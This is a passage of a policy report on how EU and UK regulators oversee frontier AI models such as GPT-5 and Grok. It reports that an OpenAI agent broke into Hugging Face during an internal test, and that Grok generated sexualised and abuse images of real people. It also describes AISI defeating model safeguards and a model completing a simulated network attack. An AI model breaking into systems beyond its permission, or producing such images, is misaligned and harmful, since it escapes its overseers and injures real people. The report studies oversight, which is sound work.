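| Recruitment tool | Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator | Articles 70 and 74 | Information about GPT-5 |
| Bank's credit-scoring tool | The national financial supervisor | Article 74(6) | Information about GPT-5 |

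In all three cases, only the Commission can enforce the rules for GPT-5 itself, under *Article 88* of the Act.

### The developer's own chatbot

The original Article 75 gave the AI Office powers over a system built by the model's own developer, but did not explicitly exclude national authorities. The AI Omnibus changed the article to make the Office "exclusively competent", according to the European Commission's consolidated text. The new version also covers systems from other companies in the same group, so a developer can't change its supervisor by having a subsidiary offer the system.

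The Omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act. This applies regardless of who developed the model. If a social network of that size adds an assistant built on GPT-5, the AI Office supervises the assistant, even though the network and OpenAI are separate companies. Under the preamble to the Omnibus, regulators are expected to start with the risk assessments and audits that the platform already has to produce. They need the company's consent to use information from a Digital Services Act case in an AI Act case, or vice versa.

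National authorities remain responsible for some systems even when the model's developer also builds the system. These include systems related to regulated products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure or the courts, and systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. According to the preamble, this is because some fields already have specialised supervisors.

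The AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over ChatGPT. It can send requests, inspect premises, and order OpenAI to give access to the chatbot, explain how it works and preserve relevant data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. If it finds a breach, it can recover the full cost of the investigation. It must notify a country's national authority before restricting the chatbot there, and must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments.

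A national authority that suspects ChatGPT breaches the AI Act has to send the AI Office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, and must give reasons if it won't.

The AI Office's sole responsibility doesn't extend to OpenAI's customers. If an employer in Copenhagen pastes job applications into ChatGPT and asks for a ranking, a Danish authority supervises the employer. Article 75(2) requires national authorities to work with the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose product like ChatGPT if they suspect it breaks the rules and customers can use it directly for a high-risk purpose. The paragraph sets no deadline and doesn't specify which authority leads.

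### A recruitment tool from another company

The German software company is independent of OpenAI, so the Bundesnetzagentur supervises its recruitment tool. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, a national authority can demand full access to the documentation and data sets that a provider used to develop a high-risk system. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests and audits have not settled the question.

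Even with full access to the records of a company that built a tool on GPT-5, an authority gets an incomplete picture of the tool. The company can hand over its instructions to the model, its own training data and its test results, but it has never seen GPT-5's weights or most of the data used to train it.

Suppose the authority finds in February 2028 that the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The company removes its own instructions and fine-tuning, and the gap remains, which suggests that the cause is in GPT-5. If the authority has made "all appropriate efforts" to get information about the model and still can't finish its investigation, it can submit a reasoned request to the AI Office. Within 30 days, the Office must supply any information it considers relevant.

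The AI Office therefore has to judge relevance in a case it isn't running. If it doesn't already hold the information, it also has to get it from OpenAI within the same 30 days. The information may not exist, since OpenAI may never have tested how GPT-5 ranks German job applications. The authority could then ask the Commission under Article 88 to use its own powers, for example to evaluate the model. Such requests must be necessary and proportionate, and Article 88 sets no deadline for a reply.

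The Omnibus may reduce the need for these requests. It allows fines for breaches of Article 25(4), which requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information the suppliers will provide. This would give the software company a stronger basis for getting answers directly from OpenAI.

Even with the right information, it can be hard to tell whether the model or the product is at fault. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* describes a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the app and not the underlying model, because the developers' additions had led the model to produce the material. The recruitment case is less clear. A bias in GPT-5 might do little harm until a company asks the model to rank people, and each company could then reasonably blame the other.

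### A bank's credit-scoring tool

Under Article 74(6), the authority that already supervises a financial institution is also responsible for the high-risk AI systems the institution provides or uses, unless the member state chooses another authority. In Germany, this would by default be BaFin, the financial supervisor. BaFin has the same access to documents, data and source code as the Bundesnetzagentur and must also ask the AI Office for information about GPT-5. According to the Act's preamble, it can carry out its AI Act checks as part of its normal supervision of the bank. Supervisors of banks in the euro area's joint supervision system should also tell the European Central Bank about anything relevant to its work.

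The rule applies only to systems directly connected with financial services. If the bank also bought the recruitment tool, the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise that tool, and the bank would answer to two authorities for two tools that run on the same model.

Which authority supervises a system can also depend on who sells it. If OpenAI itself sold the bank a credit-scoring tool, the exception for financial institutions would not seem to apply, because it covers only systems that they provide. The AI Office would supervise OpenAI as the tool's provider, and the financial supervisor would still be responsible for how the bank used it.

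### Powers that depend on the high-risk rules

National authorities can't yet use much of this. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for systems like these two tools until December 2027, along with the section of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk. The provisions on access to data sets and source code, the financial supervisors' role and the 30-day route to model information all refer to high-risk systems, so on a strict reading none of them applies to the recruitment tool today.

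For now, the Bundesnetzagentur can use its general powers over products to enforce the bans and transparency rules. It can also ask the Commission to act on GPT-5 under Article 88, which isn't limited to high-risk systems. If the tool simply ranks women lower, applicants have to rely on other laws, such as discrimination law.

Systems already on the market by the December 2027 deadline will be exempt from the requirements until their design changes significantly. According to the preamble, a single unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that launched its recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it in 2029 without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

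This exemption suits a machine that stays the same for years better than a product built on a frontier model. The software company will probably replace GPT-5 with a newer model, perhaps more than once a year. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether a new model counts as a significant change in the tool's design. If it does, most tools built on frontier models will soon lose the exemption; otherwise, a tool could become far more capable and remain exempt.

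### Countries without an authority

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming national authorities. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed only eight single points of contact in April 2026, the same number as in March. Three of those, in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, were awaiting final national decisions.

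The Commission's list understates progress. The Future of Life Institute checked whether each country had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify products. Its count on 17 June 2026 was:

| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities named | 9 |
| One named, or plans announced | 12 |
| Neither named | 6 (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece) |

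The nine included Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, all with blank entries on the Commission's list. Germany's law took effect at the end of July, bringing the total to at least ten. Countries in the middle group vary widely. Spain had founded a specialised AI agency in 2023, while Portugal had announced its market surveillance authority but had not identified a notifying authority.

In the six countries with neither authority, a job applicant who suspected that the recruitment tool broke the Act had no market surveillance authority to complain to. The gap also affects the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. All 27 countries have named these bodies, but under the Omnibus they have to request a company's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority. Austria's 19 bodies therefore had no authority through which to request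 these documents in June, although they kept any direct powers under other laws.

The Commission can open infringement proceedings against countries that missed the deadline for naming an authority. *Article 70* of the AI Act also requires each authority to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, but it sets no minimum number. Governments assess for themselves whether the resources are adequate and report to the Commission every two years.

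### One main regulator or fifteen

Germany has given the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks. Schäfer's *Bundesnetzagentur* reports that the agency's new responsibilities began on 29 July 2026 and include promoting AI innovation as well as enforcing the rules. The agency's *Single Point of Contact* describes Germany's contact point as the only one for the Commission and for counterparts in other member states.

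Ireland divided enforcement of the Act among 15 existing bodies. According to Euronews (2025), its government said this made Ireland one of the few countries fully ready to enforce it. The enterprise minister served as the single point of contact until a new national AI office, due by August 2026, could take over. Cyprus centralised the most, giving every role to its communications commissioner. The Netherlands has proposed ten authorities, including two financial supervisors.

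With a central regulator, one team can learn how frontier models fail and compare complaints about products built on them across industries. If GPT-5 caused similar errors in a recruitment tool and a medical device, two of Ireland's authorities might each treat the problem as a fault in one product unless someone compared their files. But a medicines regulator is better placed to judge whether an error would harm a patient, and 15 authorities can share technical experts more easily than one can learn 15 industries in detail.

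The difference is also smaller than it looks from the numbers, because the Act's defaults leave medical devices and bank lending to specialised authorities in Germany too. Neither country has yet had to enforce the high-risk requirements, so there is no evidence about which design works better.

### Agents with changing tasks

Dividing supervision between the AI Office and national authorities works best when a product has a stable purpose, which AI agents often lack. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate this division and could delay intervention. They note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones.

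Suppose an independent company sells a bank an office agent built on GPT-5. The bank uses it to book meetings, but later a manager asks it to shortlist job applicants and a loan officer asks it to assess a borrower. Shortlisting applicants might concern the general AI authority, and assessing the borrower might concern the financial supervisor, even though the agent is the same. The agent may not be high-risk at all if its provider intended it only for routine office work. Article 75(2), on general-purpose systems with a possible high-risk use, comes closest to covering this case, but it doesn't specify which authority should lead.

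Agents are hard to classify even under the Omnibus. It lists codes for the types of system that certification bodies may assess. One code covers systems based on general-purpose models, and another covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". An agent built on GPT-5 fits the first code, which would seem to exclude it from the second, even though the second is the one that mentions agents.

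The argument about divided supervision is weakest when the model's developer also sells the agent. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office has supervised both the model and the agent in most such cases, and it can investigate without a request from a national authority.

The argument is much stronger for the independent company's agent. The AI Office can examine GPT-5, one national authority can examine the agent, and an authority in another country may be responsible for the customer. If the agent isn't high-risk, the national authority examining it won't be able to use the 30-day route to model information, even after December 2027. It would have to rely on a request under Article 88, which has no deadline.

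A national authority can act against a dangerous product on its own market before it knows whether the model or the agent caused the problem. The split in responsibility is therefore more likely to delay finding the cause than to delay stopping the agent. A delay in stopping the agent would be a serious problem if it could do damage within hours.

For many ordinary agents, the lack of detailed product requirements may matter more than which authority is in charge. In Gardhouse and colleagues' opening example, Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine, and a later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. If Anthropic offered such an agent in the EU, the AI Office would clearly be responsible for it, but would have few product requirements to enforce because running a vending machine is not a high-risk use.

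## How financial, health, platform, data and cybersecurity regulators reach frontier models

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for models, but other authorities can question their developers. EU laws on finance, medical devices, online platforms, personal data and cybersecurity also apply to AI, and some authorities used them against AI products well before August 2026. Most of these laws regulate a service, a product or a type of business, so a model's developer has duties under them only in certain circumstances.

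| Field | Main law | Who has the duties | When a model's developer has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | If EU authorities list it as a critical supplier |
| Health | Medical Device Regulation | The manufacturer of a device | If it offers its own product for a medical purpose |
| Platforms | Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines | If it runs one |
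| Personal data | General Data Protection Regulation | Whoever decides why and how to use the data | Usually, because training data includes personal data |
| Cybersecurity | NIS2 Directive, Cyber Resilience Act | Operators in listed sectors, makers of digital products | If it runs a listed service or sells software |

### Banks and their technology suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, is meant to keep financial firms running when their technology fails or is attacked. It affects most suppliers only through their contracts with financial firms. According to *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), a guide for suppliers by the law firm Goodwin, those contracts must cover matters such as incident notification, audits, subcontracting and cooperation with regulators. If the service supports a critical function, the supplier must also take part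 in simulated attacks.

Suppose the German bank from the previous section buys access to GPT-5 directly from OpenAI for its credit-scoring tool. The bank's supervisor can check that the contract contains these terms. If OpenAI refuses to allow audits, the supervisor can act against the bank, but not against OpenAI.

Under DORA, the three European Supervisory Authorities also directly oversee suppliers that the financial system depends on. These authorities are the European Banking Authority (EBA) and its counterparts for insurance and securities markets. They chose the first critical suppliers from the contract registers that financial firms must keep, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. They considered how many important functions relied on each supplier and how easily firms could replace it.

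The European Supervisory Authorities' November 2025 list of critical ICT third-party providers has 19 companies. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* also names Bloomberg, IBM and Tata Consultancy Services. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, as První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (2026) notes.

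This oversight still reaches some frontier models, because the listed cloud companies sell access to them. If the German bank uses GPT-5 through Microsoft's cloud, the authorities can examine how Microsoft keeps that service running, but they have no listed supplier to examine if the bank buys the model from OpenAI.

The authorities can demand information from a listed supplier, inspect it and make recommendations. If the supplier withholds information, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €550,000 a day, or €100 million in total. The recommendations are not binding, but if a supplier ignores them, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend the service. The list names European subsidiaries of some American companies, and *Risk managers question US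 reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control this gives regulators over the cloud providers.

Model developers may join the list. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under direct oversight, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) and PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Denis Beau of the French central bank said at the conference that 60% of the major incidents reported in France were directly or indirectly linked to outside suppliers. Listing OpenAI would let the authorities ask about outages, backups and subcontractors, but would not make them responsible for whether GPT-5 assesses borrowers fairly.

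### What financial supervisors have said about frontier models

So far, financial supervisors have worried more about attackers using frontier models than about banks using them. According to the *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), issued by the body that monitors risks to the whole financial system (ESRB), a frontier model can turn a software flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, a task that used to take experts days or weeks. If models find many critical flaws at once, banks may have to choose between leaving systems exposed and installing fixes without proper testing, which can cause outages. The ESRB raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

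The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, wrote to their chief executives on 7 July. The letter, Buch's *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), gave them until 31 October to submit a plan for faster software fixes, better monitoring and closer checks on suppliers. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk by five months. It also reminded the banks that they remain "fully accountable" for the risks of technology they outsource.

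The EBA and its two counterparts followed with a joint statement on 31 July, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). It suggests measures for financial firms but adds no requirements. The three authorities had already questioned relevant critical suppliers about frontier models, and they expect to include AI threats in their 2027 examinations. Goodwin stresses that the statement creates no new legal duties for model developers, although their customers will probably ask them more questions. The authorities' autumn risk update again listed external dependencies and emerging technologies among the financial system's main vulnerabilities, according to the European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies* (2026).

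Supervisors were telling banks to prepare for models that the banks could not try out. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model and had not given eurozone banks access, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). The ESRB called for measures to give the EU timely access to new models, but none of the three bodies can order a developer to provide it. Adding Anthropic to the DORA list would not solve this either, because the list covers banks' technology suppliers, and attackers are not suppliers.

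Large software companies are a more practical target, because some are already on the list and banks depend on them for fixes. In December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising establish that purpose. Medical use by users alone does not make software a medical device.

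A Dutch company that builds a skin-cancer checker on GPT-5 and advertises it as one is a medical device manufacturer. It needs clinical evidence and, because the software informs a diagnosis, normally approval from an independent certification body. After launch it must report serious incidents, and the national authority can demand its documents or take the product off the market. ChatGPT doesn't become a medical device when someone sends it a photo of a mole and asks whether it looks cancerous.

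OpenAI would have none of these duties for the Dutch company's checker. Certification bodies can audit a manufacturer's suppliers where appropriate, but the manufacturer is responsible for the result. The manufacturer also bears much of the cost when OpenAI retires or changes GPT-5, because a new model may require a new assessment.

A disclaimer of medical purpose is not decisive if the product's advertising contradicts it. If OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as a way to detect skin cancer, a national authority could argue that this was a medical purpose, whatever the terms of use said. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that lets users connect their medical records, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The feature was not available in the EU at launch, so European authorities did not have to decide whether they accepted this description.

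Medical device regulators mainly issued guidance on AI in this period. In June 2025, the group of national device authorities and the AI Board jointly explained how manufacturers should apply device law and the AI Act to the same product. The guidance helps the Dutch company, but a general chatbot that makes no medical claims remains outside device law.

### Platforms and search engines

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which in this law means risks from a service's design and use, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. The Commission supervises them, can demand explanations of their algorithms, and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

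A chatbot does not fit easily into either category. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search function had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a service that writes an answer instead of listing links is legally a search engine because of the function it performs.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot with that status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*, its search function had about 159.1 million monthly users by then, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Join the DSA Big Leagues*).

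The user figures count only the search function, while the designation names ChatGPT. An important open question is whether OpenAI must assess the risks of conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web, such as one with a teenager about self-harm. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission to settle many of the open questions through its supervision over the following months.

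A model can also come under the DSA through another company's service. In October 2025, the Commission said that large models could be covered if a company integrated them into a service the Commission had already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. The duties then fall on the platform. On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements, some of which use AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) proposes measures such as verifying advertisers, which would work whichever model the scammers used and require nothing from its developer.

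### Personal data in training and answers

Data protection authorities have more direct power over models than the other regulators in this section. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to whoever decides why and how to use personal data. For example, a developer that trains a model on public posts needs a legal basis for using them. Authorities can inspect the developer, order it to stop using the data and fine it up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

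In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, issued an opinion on AI models. The Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that if the training was unlawful, an authority can order the developer to delete the data or, in some cases, the model. A bank that uses such a model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully, because unlawful training can affect whether the bank's own use is lawful.

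The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) normally leads for companies whose main EU office is in Ireland. In April 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok, xAI's model and chatbot. A company with no EU office has no lead authority, so any national authority can act. In January 2025 Italy's authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it.

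In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the DSA because she considered its transfers of user data to China unlawful. The two companies had to decide whether to remove the app from their stores. Removal would not affect the model's downloadable weights, which a European company can run on its own servers without sending data to China.

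### Cybersecurity law and the 2026 action plan

The NIS2 Directive requires companies in 18 sectors, including energy, health and cloud computing, to manage cyber risks and report major incidents. Developing AI models is not one of these sectors, but a developer may still be covered for another activity, such as running a cloud service. NIS2 also covers search engines, which it defines in much the same way as the DSA, so the decision on ChatGPT could strengthen the case for applying NIS2 to OpenAI.

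National authorities enforce NIS2, and many countries were slow to adopt it. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the Commission formally warned 19 member states for not fully adopting it. More than a year later, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan* still stressed the urgency of doing so.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of hardware and software sold in the EU. They have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, as Slaughter and May notes, and the security requirements for their products apply from December 2027. The law generally doesn't cover services that people use only online, but it does cover remote processing that a product needs to work. OpenAI's desktop app would do little without the model on OpenAI's servers, so the company may have to treat that processing as part of the product.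 A developer that sells access only through an API has a better argument that the law doesn't apply.

The Commission's action plan on cybersecurity and AI, published on 7 July 2026, relies on these laws and on the AI Act. Virkkunen announced four main measures:

- a "blueprint" for deciding who gets access to models with strong hacking abilities, and on what terms
- a secure platform for testing such models in sectors like finance and health, due by the end of 2026
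- more capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, by 2027
- a campaign to fix critical flaws in important open-source software

An action plan can't impose duties on developers, so the blueprint will depend on their cooperation unless another law supports it. EU bodies also differ in how they define frontier models. The plan covers "the most advanced AI models available or under development", and the joint statement from the EBA and its two counterparts follows that definition, as Goodwin reports. The ESRB's warning covers advanced general-purpose models that can materially affect cyber operations. An older model that attackers still find useful could meet the ESRB's definition but not the Commission's.

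### Grok under several laws

Grok shows how these laws work when authorities apply them to the same product. It is available inside the social network X, which belongs to the same group as Grok's developer, xAI. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could have Grok digitally undress real people in photos. Grok created and published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to figures in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000.

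| Authority | Law | What it examined | Steps and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | DSA | X's handling of Grok's risks | Information request in September 2025; formal investigation since January 2026, still open in early December |
| Irish DPC | GDPR | Training on users' posts | X's agreement in 2024 not to use some of the posts; inquiry since April 2025 |
| Irish DPC | GDPR | Sexualised images of real people | Inquiry since February 2026 |
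| Paris prosecutor | French criminal law | Suspected offences involving X and Grok | Search of X's Paris offices in February 2026 |
| AI Office | AI Act | AI systems that generate such images | A ban it could first enforce on 2 December 2026 |

British regulators opened their own investigations too.

The Commission had questioned X about Grok before the image scandal, in a September 2025 request that included questions about antisemitic posts Grok had generated that summer, according to the Commission statement carried by IT-Online. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok. On 26 January it opened the formal case and extended an older one on how X recommends posts (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said that the risks "seem to have materialised", according to the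 Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026).

The main question in the case is whether X assessed and reduced the risks of its service, as Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She distinguishes three variants of Grok and argues that each is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. If X could leave Grok out, other platforms could keep an AI feature out of their risk reports by treating it as a separate service.

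The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and too little data for researchers, not for Grok (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct its violations (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*). But X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September the US government applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X and the US government would probably resist a fine over Grok in the same way.

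X itself made the quickest change when it restricted the editing of photos of real people in mid-January 2026, before the Commission opened its case. Authorities in several countries were threatening action by then and some had blocked Grok, so it is hard to say how much EU law contributed. The DPC's agreement with X on training data, which followed an application to the Irish High Court in 2024, is easier to attribute to one regulator.

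Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed the new ban on tools that generate sexual deepfakes, when it could have enforced existing rules more vigorously. The DSA does seem to have been enough for Grok inside X, but it covers Grok because of X's size and obligations. The ban also covers small undressing apps, which have no such obligations. Under the ban, the Commission doesn't have to show that a platform assessed its risks badly, although the ban can't apply to images that Grok generated before it took effect.

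The AI Act's preamble could also help xAI. It suggests presuming that a model built into a very large platform meets the corresponding duties under the Act, because the platform must already manage its risks under the DSA. The presumption ends if significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. A literal reading of the presumption could let xAI benefit from a risk assessment that X never made. The Commission could reply that a preamble can't remove a duty in the Act's articles, and that xAI can't rely on a DSA process that didn't cover Grok.

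### Whether it is enough to regulate the use

Supporters of sector regulation argue that an authority has to understand a field to recognise harm there and know how to prevent it. For example, the ECB drew on years of inspections for its letter, in which it told banks to fix weaknesses that supervisors had already found and postponed less urgent work to give them time. The AI Office could not have written that letter. Restricting one model would not have had the same effect, because a bank with well-maintained systems is safer whichever model an attacker uses.

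The objection is that these regulators can see what a model does in their field but not why, and have little power to change the model. If a skin-cancer checker misses tumours on dark skin, the medical device regulator can withdraw it. But if the fault comes from GPT-5, a competitor's checker built on the same model may share it, and nobody will notice until someone tests that checker too.

How much the objection matters depends on who owns the model. In the Grok case, the same group runs the platform and develops the model, so the Commission can ask it to explain both. If X used an unrelated company's model, the Commission would learn much less about that model from a DSA investigation. The objection is also weak for data protection authorities, because the GDPR applies to training itself. But these authorities examine how a developer used personal data, not whether its model can hack into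 a bank's systems.

Attacks by outsiders are the strongest argument against relying on sector regulators alone. The ECB can tell every bank in the eurozone to improve its defences, but it can't require Anthropic to test a model for hacking ability or to limit who gets access. The AI Act gives those powers to the AI Office. The Office also receives test results for systemic-risk models. These results would help the ECB judge how quickly banks need to act, but DORA has no procedure for supervisors to get them.

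### Overlapping reports

Suppose attackers exploit a flaw in a bank's customer assistant, which runs on GPT-5 in a rented cloud, and steal account data. Several companies may have to report the same incident:

| Law | Who reports | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | The bank | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it |
| NIS2 | The cloud company, if its service was significantly affected | 24 hours |
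| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker of the software with the flaw | 24 hours |
| GDPR | The bank | 72 hours |
| AI Act, under the Code | OpenAI, if its model was involved in a serious breach | 5 days |

The reports go to different authorities and cover different questions, so some duplication is reasonable. The bank knows whose data the attackers took, and OpenAI knows whether the model behaved unexpectedly. But there may be nobody who sees both reports. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several of these laws, which would make the reports easier to compare.

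### Uses that no one fully covers

Medical questions to general chatbots are probably the largest gap in regulation by number of users. Medical device law applies only to products with a medical purpose, and the AI Act's high-risk rules for medical products depend on device law. The DSA may fill part of the gap for ChatGPT from January 2027, because very large services must assess their effects on public health. OpenAI would then have to assess the overall risk, but it wouldn't need clinical evidence that ChatGPT's answers are right. Chatbots with fewer than 45 million EU users don't have to make this assessment.

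Direct sales of models to banks are another gap in oversight. Each bank can audit its own contract, but until the European authorities list a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, no financial authority can examine how a failure at that developer would affect all the banks at once.

The July incidents show a different kind of gap. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when it was not serving a bank, a patient or a platform's users. NIS2 does not list model development, and the Cyber Resilience Act deals with products. Data protection law might apply if the agent took personal data. Otherwise, oversight of the test depended almost entirely on the AI Act, whose exemption for testing before release is disputed.

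## How the United Kingdom oversees the same models

The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act. A developer can release a frontier model there without notifying anyone, writing a safety framework or letting outsiders test it. Oversight depends on voluntary tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and on the regulators for finance, online services, personal data and medicines. A cybersecurity bill in its final stages in Parliament would add powers aimed at AI developers.

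The division of work dates from a 2023 white paper, which asked existing regulators to follow five general principles, such as safety and fairness, and created no new regulator. Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but it has not introduced a bill to create them. A House of Commons committee has since identified ten gaps in UK oversight.

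In 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the science and technology department. Responsibility for AI moved to the Cabinet Office and responsibility for cybersecurity to the culture department, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The bill containing the new powers over AI developers therefore belongs to a different department from the AI minister's.

### The AI Security Institute

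AISI grew out of a £100 million taskforce that the government set up in 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit that November, where leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test their models before release. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

In a speech on 12 October 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI has over a hundred technical experts. In 2025 the institute reported a budget of £66 million a year. Several of its senior researchers came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it has staff who know how developers train and test models. AISI has no power to demand documents, enter premises, fine a company or stop a release.

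### How a test before release works

Testing begins when a developer agrees to give AISI early access to an unreleased model, usually through a programming interface and sometimes with weaker safeguards than the public version will have. AISI's teams then test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, help with hacking, or the model acting outside its operators' control, and they try to break the safeguards. They normally have days or weeks, and the planned release date limits how much they can do.

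AISI gives its findings to the developer, which decides whether to change the model or delay the release. AISI does not certify models as safe. The public sees only part of its work, through the evaluations AISI publishes and the summaries of others that developers include in the documents they issue with a new model.

AISI also publishes work that is useful well beyond a single model release, including Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which combined results from many models. By then, the institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although this took its experts over seven hours for one recent model, compared with ten minutes for an earlier one.

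If a company refuses access before release, AISI has to wait until the model is public and test it like any other customer. In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading developers had still not given AISI pre-release access, five months after the Bletchley summit. Relations improved, but companies still decided when to share their models. Google told Time in August 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking a public commitment, but it faced no legal consequences.

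A developer's consent may not be enough to secure access either. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The wording suggests that the US Government helped arrange the access, though it doesn't specify how.

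### A simulated attack on a company network

In its April 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI built a simulated corporate network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model made ten attempts.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 (next best) |
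|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 22 | 16 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 3 of 10 | None |

No earlier model had completed the attack, but the simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result shows that the model could attack a small, poorly defended network once it had a way in, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model could do against a bank with a security team.

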